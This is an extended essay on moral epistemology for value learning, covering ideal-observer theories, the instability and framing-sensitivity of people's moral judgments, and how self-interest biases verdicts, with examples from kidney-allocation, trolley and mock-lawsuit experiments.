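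Sobel replied that a person's desires concern things as they really are. A man who reaches for a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin doesn't want what is in the glass. Correcting his belief therefore shows what he wanted all along, and doesn't depend on any independent truth about value. Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply seems right about false beliefs, but it does much less to justify the other conditions, such as calmness. An angry woman who wants her rival to fail may fully understand what failure would be like, and calming her down changes what she wants instead of clarifying it.

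A realist can avoid the objection by treating the ideal observer as a good instrument and not as the source of moral truth. The likelihood then needs one more link:

P(actual verdict | fact) = Σ P(actual verdict | ideal verdict) × P(ideal verdict | fact)

For Firth, the last factor is by definition one when the ideal verdict matches the fact and zero otherwise. For the realist, its value is unknown, and experiments on information or partiality cannot measure it. Street's evolutionary argument also applies to it, because even a calm, well-informed person starts from tendencies that natural selection produced.

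### Who decides what is ideal?

*Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001) notes that virtue theorists often define right action by what virtuous people do, and argues that they are mistaken but that an ideal-observer theory can capture what is attractive in the idea. Defining the ideal judge as a virtuous person risks circularity. If we can recognise virtuous people only by their right actions, we need to know which actions are right before we can find the judges. A designer who recruits annotators because they give the answers she considers correct has the same problem, since their accuracy by her standard measures only how often they agree with her.

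Rawls avoids this by defining competence without mentioning a judge's verdicts or principles. He chooses traits that help people find things out in general, and contrasts them with ideologies that credit one race or class with special insight. But moral assumptions can still enter in a less obvious way, because a judge has to know the relevant facts, and people with different moral views disagree about which facts are relevant. Firth avoids that difficulty by giving his observer all the facts, which exposes him to Sobel's objection.

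The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry about idealised versions of oneself. He imagines a fully informed Joe with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. The actual Joe can't understand these patterns or see their point, and would prefer happy puppies. He would share the idealised Joe's values if he went through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether the process revealed something precious or just turned him into an alien. More ordinary processes raise the same question. If a novel turned altruists into egoists without telling them anything false, it is unclear whether an ideal judge would read it.

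Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right process for improving a person, and finds problems with each. If nobody's attitudes determine the process, it is hard to justify including empathy or calm without assuming that they are good. If a person's actual attitudes determine it, she can't be mistaken about how to improve herself, and she may also be torn about it. If her idealised attitudes determine it, the definition is circular. It also isn't enough for the improved person to approve of the process that produced her, because a successfully brainwashed person would approve too.

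He also takes seriously the reply that different processes might converge, or at least agree on a lot. Few of his possible selves would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as they could. Convergence is a reasonable hope for cases like gratuitous cruelty, where it is hard to think of an improvement to ordinary people that would lead them to approve of it. The reply is less comforting on questions that already divide thoughtful people, where a value learner most needs help.

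### What if ideal observers disagree?

On Firth's definition, an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. If only some would, the act is not wrong, but the observers would not all find it permissible either. A learner would then need a third hypothesis, under which the question has no single answer. Smith accepted that if fully rational people would not converge, there would be no moral facts of the kind he described. Lewis was more willing to let values vary between groups, in which case the learner needs a separate likelihood for each group.

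A learner could instead estimate the share s of people whose ideal selves would condemn the act. Suppose each person gives her ideal self's verdict 80% of the time. The proportion who say "wrong" should then be

0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6 × s

If 62 out of 100 people say "wrong", the best estimate of s is 70%. A learner that assumed a single right answer and independent judges would multiply the odds that the act is wrong by four for each of the 62 and divide them by four for each of the other 38. It would end up with odds of about 280 trillion to one, although an estimated 30% of the ideal judges would not condemn the act.

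The learner could notice a problem, because judges who are 80% reliable about a single truth should split about 80 to 20, not 62 to 38. But that check works only if the learner already knows the judges are 80% reliable. If it has to estimate reliability from the same answers, it can explain them equally well by a single truth and judges who are 62% reliable. Experiments that improve the judges could help separate the two explanations. If people agreed more once they were informed and had no personal stake, error would probably account for much of the original split. In Kurschilgen's experiment, people became less selfish but disagreed more.

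## How much do a person's moral judgments vary when nothing relevant has changed?

People rarely change their answers to clear-cut moral questions, but on hard ones they depart from their usual answer roughly 10% to 20% of the time. Researchers can measure this variation by asking the same question again, even if they don't know which answers are right. This variation is only part of a person's total error, because someone may give the same wrong answer every time.

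### Bias and noise

Suppose a judge scores the badness of the doctor's lie on many occasions. If m is the true score, x is her score on one occasion and μ is her own long-run average, then

average of (x − m)² = (μ − m)² + average of (x − μ)²

The left side is her mean squared error, and the right side is her squared bias plus the variance of her noise, or random error. The equation holds because x − m is the sum of μ − m and x − μ. Squaring that sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because her deviations from her own average cancel out.

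In the earlier example, the true score was 50, the average score was 63 and the random errors had a standard deviation of 20. For a single judge with those figures, the squared bias is 169 and the noise variance is 400, which add up to a mean squared error of 569. Bias here includes any error that stays the same each time she answers, even if other people share it.

If she scores the lie twice, the true score and the bias are the same both times, so subtracting one score from the other cancels them. This leaves the difference between two random errors, which has twice the variance of a single error. A researcher would find an average squared difference of 800 and halve it to get the variance of a single error, 400. The researcher would get the same result if the true score were 5.

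For yes-or-no answers, we can use the earlier calculation from repeated questions. If a judge's two answers differ 18% of the time, and she slips from her usual answer independently with probability s each time, then

2 × s × (1 − s) = 0.18

Her slip rate is 10%. To split her error into bias and noise, we can count "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0.

| How often she says "wrong" | The truth | Squared bias | Noise variance | Answers that are mistaken |
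|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 90% | Not wrong | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | Not wrong | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last two rows describe perfectly stable judges, one always right and the other always wrong. A man brought up to think slavery permissible may say so every time he is asked, and asking again would never reveal his mistake. Instability is more informative than stability, because a judge with a slip rate of 10% must be wrong at least 10% of the time, whatever the truth is.

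The 10% figure holds only if she is equally likely to slip on every question. If she were perfectly consistent on 64% of questions and guessed on the other 36%, her answers would also differ 18% of the time, but her average slip rate would be 18%. People may also remember and repeat their earlier answers, which would make them seem more stable than they are.

### Choosing between kidney patients

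Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients switched from side to side and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another, all of whom gave at least 300 answers.

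In the larger study, three of the six repeated pairs were easy. In one, for example, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain ten years and be unable to work. Nearly everyone chose the first patient, and people gave their usual answer 99.6% of the time. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, but the second would gain ten more years of life. People chose the first patient 53% of the time, and they gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. For the other two hard pairs, they gave their usual answer 86% and 88% of the time. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

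These percentages make people look more consistent than comparing two of their answers would. A person who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time gives different answers 24% of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change their answer in fewer than 2% of trials. On the hard pairs, they also took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average to give their unusual answers than their usual ones. The number of features that differed between the patients didn't explain the instability either, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair in which the patients differed in all five features.

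The closeness of the decision was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people were less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer together (r = 0.43). The Boltzmann likelihood predicts this pattern. With β = 1, a person gives her usual answer 99% of the time if the scores differ by 4.6, and 86% of the time if they differ by 1.8.

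Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The comparison is uneven, because each single-session model used only about 60 answers, whereas the models of different people used answers from every session. Even for an imaginary judge who followed fixed rules perfectly, the single-session models agreed on only 89% of pairs. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person therefore probably comes from having too few answers to fit each model well.

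### Noise or a change of mind?

A person who changes her answer may have made a slip, or she may have thought again and reached a better view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of both in a larger kidney study. The researchers analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The study began with 1,410 people, and the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than three valid sessions, so the remaining group may be more careful than most people.

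The patients differed in up to eight features. In the two easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest pairs, four features favoured each patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the features were more evenly split.

The true instability is probably somewhat higher. Someone who judged the same pair six times by tossing a coin would seem to give her "usual" answer 66% of the time on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

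Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable on pairs they considered difficult, and that people who relied on more features gave less stable answers overall. They conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. But random noise would also change more answers when a decision is close, so an association with difficulty can't rule out noise as the only cause.

The timing of the changes is better evidence. Suppose one person answers A, A, A, B, B, B to the same question over six occasions, and another answers A, B, B, A, B, A. Both chose A half the time, but the first seems to have changed her mind and the second to be wavering. If all changes were independent slips, a person's answers would be as similar two weeks apart as two days apart. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and found that models of the same person agreed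 slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). This suggests that some people's views drifted slightly.

They then split people at the median by how often their answers changed and by how much their fitted models changed. For the 147 people who were stable on both measures, the models came to depend more on the most important feature. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and started ignoring the rest. The 153 who were unstable on both measures kept using many features but changed the weights considerably. They might have been revising their views, judging each pair separately or paying less attention.

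A designer would want an AI system to learn a considered change of view and ignore the effects of fatigue. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot distinguish the two, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well. That would help, but people who had made a mistake might invent a reason afterwards.

People with unstable judgments were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers did worse overall, and the gap between the two groups was 5 points. Some gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of a person's usual answers will be wrong 20% of the time if she departs from them 20% of the time. The way people were grouped also contributes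 to the gap, since someone whose fitted model changes from session to session is bound to be hard to predict.

For the people who were unstable on both measures, a model's error rate rose as they answered more questions after the session used to train it. This happened for three of the four training sessions, and the fourth showed a weaker trend in the same direction (p = 0.06). A constant rate of slips would not make errors more frequent over time, so these people's answers were probably drifting as well as noisy. This does not show whether their later views were any better.

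### Asking about the same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, let people say how strongly they felt or that they had no view, whereas participants in the kidney studies always had to choose one patient. They asked 288 people, mostly in the UK, about six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five people. Participants rated whether the person should do it from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later with the characters' names changed.

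| Dilemma | Changed their rating | Moved to the other side of the midpoint | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Transplant | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Baby | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Overall | 49% | 14% | 0.66 |

On average, 14% of people reversed their verdict, and another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, so the reversals weren't just small movements around the midpoint. More than half of participants (54%) reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

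Psychologists usually report the correlation between people's first and second ratings, but this can mislead readers about how often people change their minds. The transplant dilemma, for example, had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation. A correlation measures how well the first ratings predict who will give higher or lower ratings the second time. If nearly everyone gives a similar rating, small changes can lower the correlation even though few people reverse their verdicts.

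*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer et al., 2017) also reports a correlation of 0.66 when 122 adults judged a set of dilemmas twice, and describes the judgments as highly consistent. But the correlation was between each person's average answers across five dilemmas. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so answers to single dilemmas were probably less stable.

Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas like these were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements, even though the dilemmas are deliberately difficult.

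To find out whether people had reasons for changing their minds, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked about the dilemmas a third time, a week after the second. A change based on reasons should usually last. But the odds of a reversal between the second and third ratings were about five times higher after an earlier reversal, as we would expect if a person slipped once and then returned to her usual answer. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. People don't always know why they changed an answer, but both results suggest that most of the changes weren't based on reasons.

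Participants may have taken imaginary dilemmas less seriously than they would take real ones, in which case their moral views could be more stable than their answers. But a value learner trained on those answers would still be learning from noisy data.

### The same facts in different words

Repeating a question in the same words can't reveal errors caused by the wording, because both answers contain them. Researchers can look for these errors by describing the same options in two ways. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it.

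The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any argument. If two descriptions are morally equivalent, someone who reaches incompatible verdicts about them must be mistaken at least once, and a way of judging that often produces such mistakes is unreliable. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that people need independent confirmation of their intuitions before they can trust them. He has also used order effects, in which people judge a dilemma differently depending on which dilemmas they have already seen. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported an early example in 1996.

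Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that moral intuitions are fairly reliable, because about 80% of them stay the same when the frame changes. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) objects that this figure comes from comparing the percentages of people who gave each answer under the two frames. Most experiments show each frame to different people, so the difference between the percentages is only the net effect, after changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the disease experiment, the net effect was 50 points, but anywhere from 50% to 94% of people might have answered differently under the other frame.

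McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues combined data from 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment described the options in terms of gains in one frame and losses in the other, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw each frame, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). The effect was 0.55 for the original disease problem and 0.46 across all other scenarios, so it isn't peculiar to that problem.

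Journals seem to have been more likely to publish small studies when they found large effects. After McDonald and colleagues corrected for this, the average effect fell to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 would shift the share giving a particular answer by about 20 percentage points, such as from 40% to 60%, and an effect of 0.22 would shift it by about 9 points. The uncorrected figure is therefore close to Demaree-Cotton's, and the corrected one is smaller. The disagreement is mostly about what to conclude from these averages about reliability.

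If 20% of people would change their answer between two equivalent frames, each of them is mistaken under at least one frame, so at least 10% of all answers across the two frames are mistaken. Moral judgments could therefore be up to 90% reliable. But the net effect is only the minimum share of people who would change their answer, and those who wouldn't may be mistaken under both frames.

Showing both frames to the same people would reveal how many of them change their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

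Defenders of intuition can also question whether the frames are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, while "400 people will die" sounds more final. Someone who reads them that way could answer differently without making a mistake. McDonald and colleagues reply that this has to be settled case by case. Such readings probably explain some of the effect, in which case the average overstates how often people contradict themselves.

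The philosopher Joshua May argues that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and by small amounts. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reply that this would still be a problem. That seems right for high-stakes decisions, where even a 10% error rate matters a lot. Their reply is less convincing as an argument that no moral intuition can justify a belief by itself. People's judgments about the easy kidney cases were almost perfectly stable, and their judgments about gratuitous cruelty may be equally hard to sway.

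How people are asked for a moral judgment can matter as much as how the case is described. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in which the way people gave their judgments could reverse which of two acts they judged more moral. If ratings and direct comparisons can produce opposite rankings, a value learner that uses only one of them will not detect the conflict.

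The evidence for some other supposedly irrelevant influences is weaker. Many experiments reported that people condemn acts more harshly when something unrelated, such as a bad smell, has disgusted them, but several attempts to replicate the effect failed. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found a small average effect (d = 0.11), which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias (d = −0.01). By contrast, researchers have replicated the original disease experiment many times.

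### Do philosophers do better?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that moral philosophers are more reliable than other people, even though philosophers have thought about the cases before and know about framing effects. They cite work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which morally irrelevant influences on other people's judgments also affected philosophers. Training evidently doesn't make people immune to these influences, though philosophers could still be better judges in other ways, such as by noticing relevant facts.

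Philosophers' judgments might also vary less from week to week, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't test this. Less variation wouldn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. A utilitarian who derived every verdict from her theory could give the same answer each week, however the question was worded, and any remaining error would be bias.

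## How do self-interest and motivated reasoning make many people err together?

People who gain from the same verdict tend to notice the same evidence, favour the same principles and doubt the same objections, so they err in the same direction. This shared error won't be revealed by asking them again or cancelled by asking more people with the same interest. Researchers can detect it without knowing the correct verdict by randomly assigning people opposite interests and comparing their verdicts on the same facts.

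### The stake equation

A judge's stake is what she gains or loses from a verdict. In the simplest model of its effect,

judgment = m + k × s + e

where m and e are the true value and random error, as before, s is her stake, and k is how far each unit of stake moves her judgment. The stake is positive if she gains from a higher answer, negative if she loses from one, and zero if she doesn't care.

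Suppose the fair rent for a flat is £1,000 a month and k is £100. Landlords, with a stake of 1, will put the fair rent at £1,100 on average, and tenants, with a stake of −1, at £900. A poll with three landlords for every tenant would average about £1,050, however large it was, because the error in the average is k times the average stake.

### How a stake changes a verdict

In motivated reasoning, a wish for a particular conclusion steers a person's thinking, usually without the person noticing. It can begin with what people see. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a classic study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students counted the infractions in a rough football game between their universities. Students from each university counted fewer infractions by their own team than students from the other university did. Some people also avoid learning how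 a choice that benefits them affects someone else, even when they could find out for free and would have been generous if they had known.

People can also choose the moral principle that benefits them. In another experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, participants imagined that they or another person had worked seven hours for $25, and that the other of the two had worked ten. On average, participants who imagined working ten hours thought they should get $35.24, while those who imagined working seven thought the other person should get $30.29. Equal pay would be $25 and equal hourly pay would be $35.71, and both are respectable ideas of fairness. If every participant had chosen one of these two amounts, the averages would mean that 96% of the ten-hour group chose equal hourly pay, but only 49% of the seven-hour group did.

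The psychologist Eric Uhlmann and his colleagues found in 2009 that political sympathies can have a similar effect. They asked Americans whether it was permissible to sacrifice one man to save a larger group. Some participants read that the man was called Chip Ellsworth III, which suggested he was white, and others that he was called Tyrone Payton, which suggested he was black. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, while more conservative participants showed no such difference. When liberals judged both versions in turn, their second answer matched their first. They apparently thought one principle should cover both men, but the name they saw first influenced which principle they endorsed. In another experiment, conservatives were more accepting of unintended civilian deaths when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American.

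A third way people err is by checking only the arguments they don't like. Suppose there are four equally strong arguments for a verdict and four against, and half of those on each side have a flaw that careful checking would expose. Checking all eight would leave two on each side, but someone who favors the verdict and checks only the four against it is left with four for and two against. If each argument doubles or halves the odds, she will be 80% confident in the verdict when she should be 50% confident. Every flaw she found was real, so a critic who reviewed her objections one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

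### Plaintiffs and defendants

The best-known test of self-serving judgment uses a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one side and give both sides the same 27 pages of ambiguous evidence. Participants then guess what a judge awarded and say what settlement would be fair. In a 1993 version with 160 students, plaintiffs' guesses were $14,527 higher than defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher. These gaps are large compared with the actual award of $30,560.

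Random assignment matters because real plaintiffs may differ from real defendants in their values and knowledge. A coin toss doesn't change the strength of the motorcyclist's case, so if the two sides disagree on average by more than chance would explain, their roles must have caused the difference.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) repeated the exercise with 468 American law students acting as lawyers, and raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation. About half of the students listed the weaknesses in their own case before giving their figures.

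| | Plaintiff–defendant gap in predicted award | Plaintiff–defendant gap in fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
| No list | $8,172 | $16,351 |
| Listed weaknesses | −$3,065 | $15,684 |

Among students who made no list, the plaintiff's lawyers thought about $55,500 was fair and the defendant's lawyers about $39,100. If the case has one fair settlement, f, these averages can't both be right. In thousands of dollars,

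|55.5 − f| + |39.1 − f| ≥ 16.4

so the two groups' averages are wrong by at least $8,200 on average, whatever f is. If the stakes are also equal and opposite, the stake equation gives a k of $8,200 and an f of $47,300. But the experiment can't rule out an error that both sides share. If all the students undervalued pain by $10,000, the gap would be the same and the estimate of f would be $10,000 too low.

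The gaps in predictions were not statistically significant, with or without the list, while the gaps in fairness were. The students could win up to $100 for an accurate prediction about the judge, but nobody could check their views of fairness. The students also expected to negotiate over the case later, so some may have stated an opening position instead of a sincere view.

Babcock and colleagues had found that listing weaknesses had a larger effect on predictions. They gave 98 business students half an hour to settle the case in pairs, and charged each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. Listing weaknesses cut the gap in predictions from $21,783 to $4,676 and raised the share of pairs who settled from 65% to 96%. Merely telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier research. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think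 they were immune themselves.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer told some participants their role before they read the evidence and others only afterwards. About 28% of pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. A role learned afterwards can't affect how someone reads the evidence, so biased reading probably explains much of the failure to settle.

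Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles beforehand again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison with the original gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous. Their result weakens the evidence that the bias prevents settlements more than the evidence that it exists. Stark and Milyavsky found a gap in fairness judgments of about half a standard deviation, close to the 1993 figure.

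A role can distort judgment even when no money is at stake. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article about settling lawsuits, describes an experiment in which Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students to sides in a mock appeal. The students judged that both the evidence and the moral value of their arguments strongly supported their assigned side.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides argued from salaries in comparable districts, but the unions tended to name better-paying districts than the boards did. The negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides, so some of the difference may reflect what each side knew about local schools.

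### Dividing money

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, tried to separate people who knowingly take too much from people who persuade themselves that they deserve it. Pairs of participants prepared letters for mailing and earned money for a joint account. One participant, the "dictator", then divided the money however she liked. Konow's standard of fairness holds people responsible only for what they can control:

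fair share = own letters ÷ both people's letters × total earnings

Suppose two people each prepare ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credits one with 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 cents. Together they earn $10, and the fair share is $5 each. The first could still claim $7.50 on the principle that people should keep what they earn.

Dictators who divided money between two strangers mostly followed the formula, but those who divided it between themselves and someone else did not. Either greed or self-deception could explain the difference, so Konow had other dictators make both kinds of division. A dictator who knows she is being greedy has no reason to divide the strangers' money unfairly, but one who has come to believe in a convenient principle may apply it to them too. Konow concludes that self-deception played a substantial part. The distinction matters for an observer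 learning from what people say, because self-deception distorts their moral views, while greed alone may not.

People can hold convenient beliefs about each other as well as about principles. In the game used in *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia, 2010), the recipient could accept a side payment that reduced the total to be shared. Some dictators could take more of the recipient's tokens than others. Those dictators took more and were also more likely to think badly of the recipient. The recipients didn't know about this difference, so it gave the dictators no reason to expect worse behavior from them.

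In a series of experiments that began in 1997, C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested for self-serving conduct by having participants privately assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task offered a chance of a prize, and the other was dull. The researchers provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought tossing it was the fairest method. About half of the participants tossed it, and about 90% of those gave themselves the better task. Even without knowing how any one coin landed, we can infer that if half of the tosses favoured the participants, roughly four in five of those who lost the toss ignored the result.

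The people who had tossed the coin and taken the better task rated their conduct as more moral than those who had taken it without a toss did. Labelling the sides of the coin to remove ambiguity made little difference, but when participants sat in front of a mirror, those who tossed the coin got the better task only about half the time. These groups were small, often with only ten or so tosses each. Still, most participants seemed to know what was fair, so their answers to "what is the fairest method?" would have been better evidence about fairness than their answers to "did you act morally?".

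### Judging people who benefit us

Having a stake in someone else's wrongdoing can also affect how people judge it. In three experiments published in 2014, Konrad Bocian and Bogdan Wojciszke had participants watch another person break a rule or cheat. Participants who gained from the act judged the person much more leniently, apparently because they liked the person more. When the researchers gave participants a reason to dislike the wrongdoer, the leniency disappeared.

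In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) looked for ways to reduce this bias. In their first study, nearly 700 Americans typed tongue twisters and were told they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then penalized both typists. In one condition, the decider unfairly gave the larger penalty to the more accurate typist, which saved the participant 50p. In the other, the decider fairly gave the larger penalty to the participant. The decider and the other typist were fictitious.

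Some participants first read an explanation of the self-interest bias and how to avoid it, which eliminated the bias. Requiring people to justify their judgments did not reduce it in three further studies with 2,239 participants. A fifth study, of 641 people, found no evidence that combining the two methods worked.

The explanation's success is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues had predicted that participants who read it would rate the unfair and fair deciders as equally moral, but an unbiased judge should presumably rate the fair one higher. The explanation also told people that their judgments should depend on whether an action violates a norm, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Babcock and colleagues' disputants, who had more to lose, did not improve when they learned about their bias.

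### Slavery and its defenders

Researchers can't randomly assign people to own slaves, so the evidence about whole societies is weaker. But American defences of slavery show the same kinds of reasoning on a much larger scale. Many slaveholders of Thomas Jefferson's generation had called slavery an evil that they could not safely end. By 1837, when cotton had made slavery far more profitable, the slaveholding senator John C. Calhoun was calling it "a positive good".

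Defenders of slavery compared well-fed slaves with destitute factory workers in the North, which made material care seem important and freedom seem less so. They also explained away unwelcome evidence. Slaves' desire to escape seems like good evidence that slavery was bad for them, but in 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, described it as a mental illness. In the 1840s, the Methodist and Baptist churches each split between North and South over slavery, although both sides read the same Bible.

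Profit can't fully explain the defences of slavery. Most white Southerners owned no slaves, though many hoped to own some or feared what emancipation would bring. The defences also hardened because abolitionists had become more vocal. Self-interest shifts a group's average judgment, but some members still judge against their own interests. The Quakers of Philadelphia, many of whom had owned slaves, resolved in 1776 to expel members who refused to free their slaves.

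Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, suspects that many people who committed grave wrongs sincerely believed they were doing right. He argues that our own society is probably, without knowing it, doing something comparable in severity and scale to victimising a million people a year, and that many of its members share the responsibility.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, and many were proud of their morals. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and he points out that his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

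We judge this record by our present values, which are themselves in doubt. Even so, at least one society has sincerely held a terrible moral view, because if past societies were right about slavery and conquest, then we are wrong about them. The doubt does weaken the step from "most societies were wrong" to "ours probably is", because we can't say which societies were wrong without trusting our own values.

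Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident of each of 15 independent claims, such as that our prisons or our neglect of the world's poor are not moral catastrophes. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, about 46%. He thinks this understates the risk of error, partly because some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance of making none would be only 25%.

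Shared error has the opposite effect. Suppose all 15 claims rest on one assumption that suits us, so that they are either all true or all false. The chance that we have made no mistake is then 95%, but if we have made one, we have made all 15. The expected number of mistakes is 0.75 whether the errors are independent or shared. Self-interest probably links some of Williams's examples, since ignoring distant poverty and eating cheap meat both save us money. But it doesn't explain all of them. He also considers the possibility that women who continue accidental pregnancies out of a sense of duty are accepting burdens they have no duty to accept, which would be a shared error against their own interests.

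### When every judge has the same stake

Comparing plaintiffs with defendants works because there are people on both sides, but when humans judge how they may treat animals, the animals can't give verdicts. If every judge has a stake of 1, the stake equation becomes judgment = (m + k) + e, and no number of verdicts can separate m from k. A shared stake distorts yes-or-no verdicts the same way a shared audience does.

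The stakes could be very large. Williams points out that if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is as bad as killing a million people.

Researchers can't recruit people who share the animals' interests, but they can vary how strongly people feel their own interest in eating meat. In 2010, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian had participants eat either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status. In 2012, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues asked meat-eaters to rate the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep, one living in a field and the other on its way to slaughter. The meat-eaters gave lower ratings to whichever animal was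 to be slaughtered.

Where an animal is being sent is no evidence about its mind, so at least some of these ratings were mistaken. Jacobs and colleagues found the effect again in a larger replication published in 2024. The effect is modest, but the study tested only a reminder that people eat animals, not a lifetime of eating them.

An observer might try to estimate what people would think if they had no stake. Suppose people who eat meat daily score the wrongness of factory farming at 40 out of 100 on average, and people who eat half as much score it at 50. Extending the line to people who eat none gives 60. But this assumes that halving the stake halves its effect, and that diet influences opinion rather than the reverse. Many vegetarians gave up meat because they already thought farming was cruel, so the observer can't simply use their verdicts as the estimate either.

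Living people also share interests that conflict with those of future people, who will bear some of the burden of what we burn, borrow and use up. We can partly check for this bias, as we can't with animals, because we are the future people of earlier generations. When people today judge how much their great-grandparents should have sacrificed for them, self-interest may lead them to overstate what one generation owes the next, whereas it may lead them to understate it when they judge what they owe their own great-grandchildren. If they gave the same answer in both cases, self-interest would be a less plausible explanation for it.

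### Are disinterested judges better?

An observer should sometimes trust people who have something at stake, because the people an act affects often know most about it. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, had an obvious interest in its abolition, but he could also describe it better than any impartial visitor. An observer who discounted his testimony because of his stake would have discarded some of the best evidence available.

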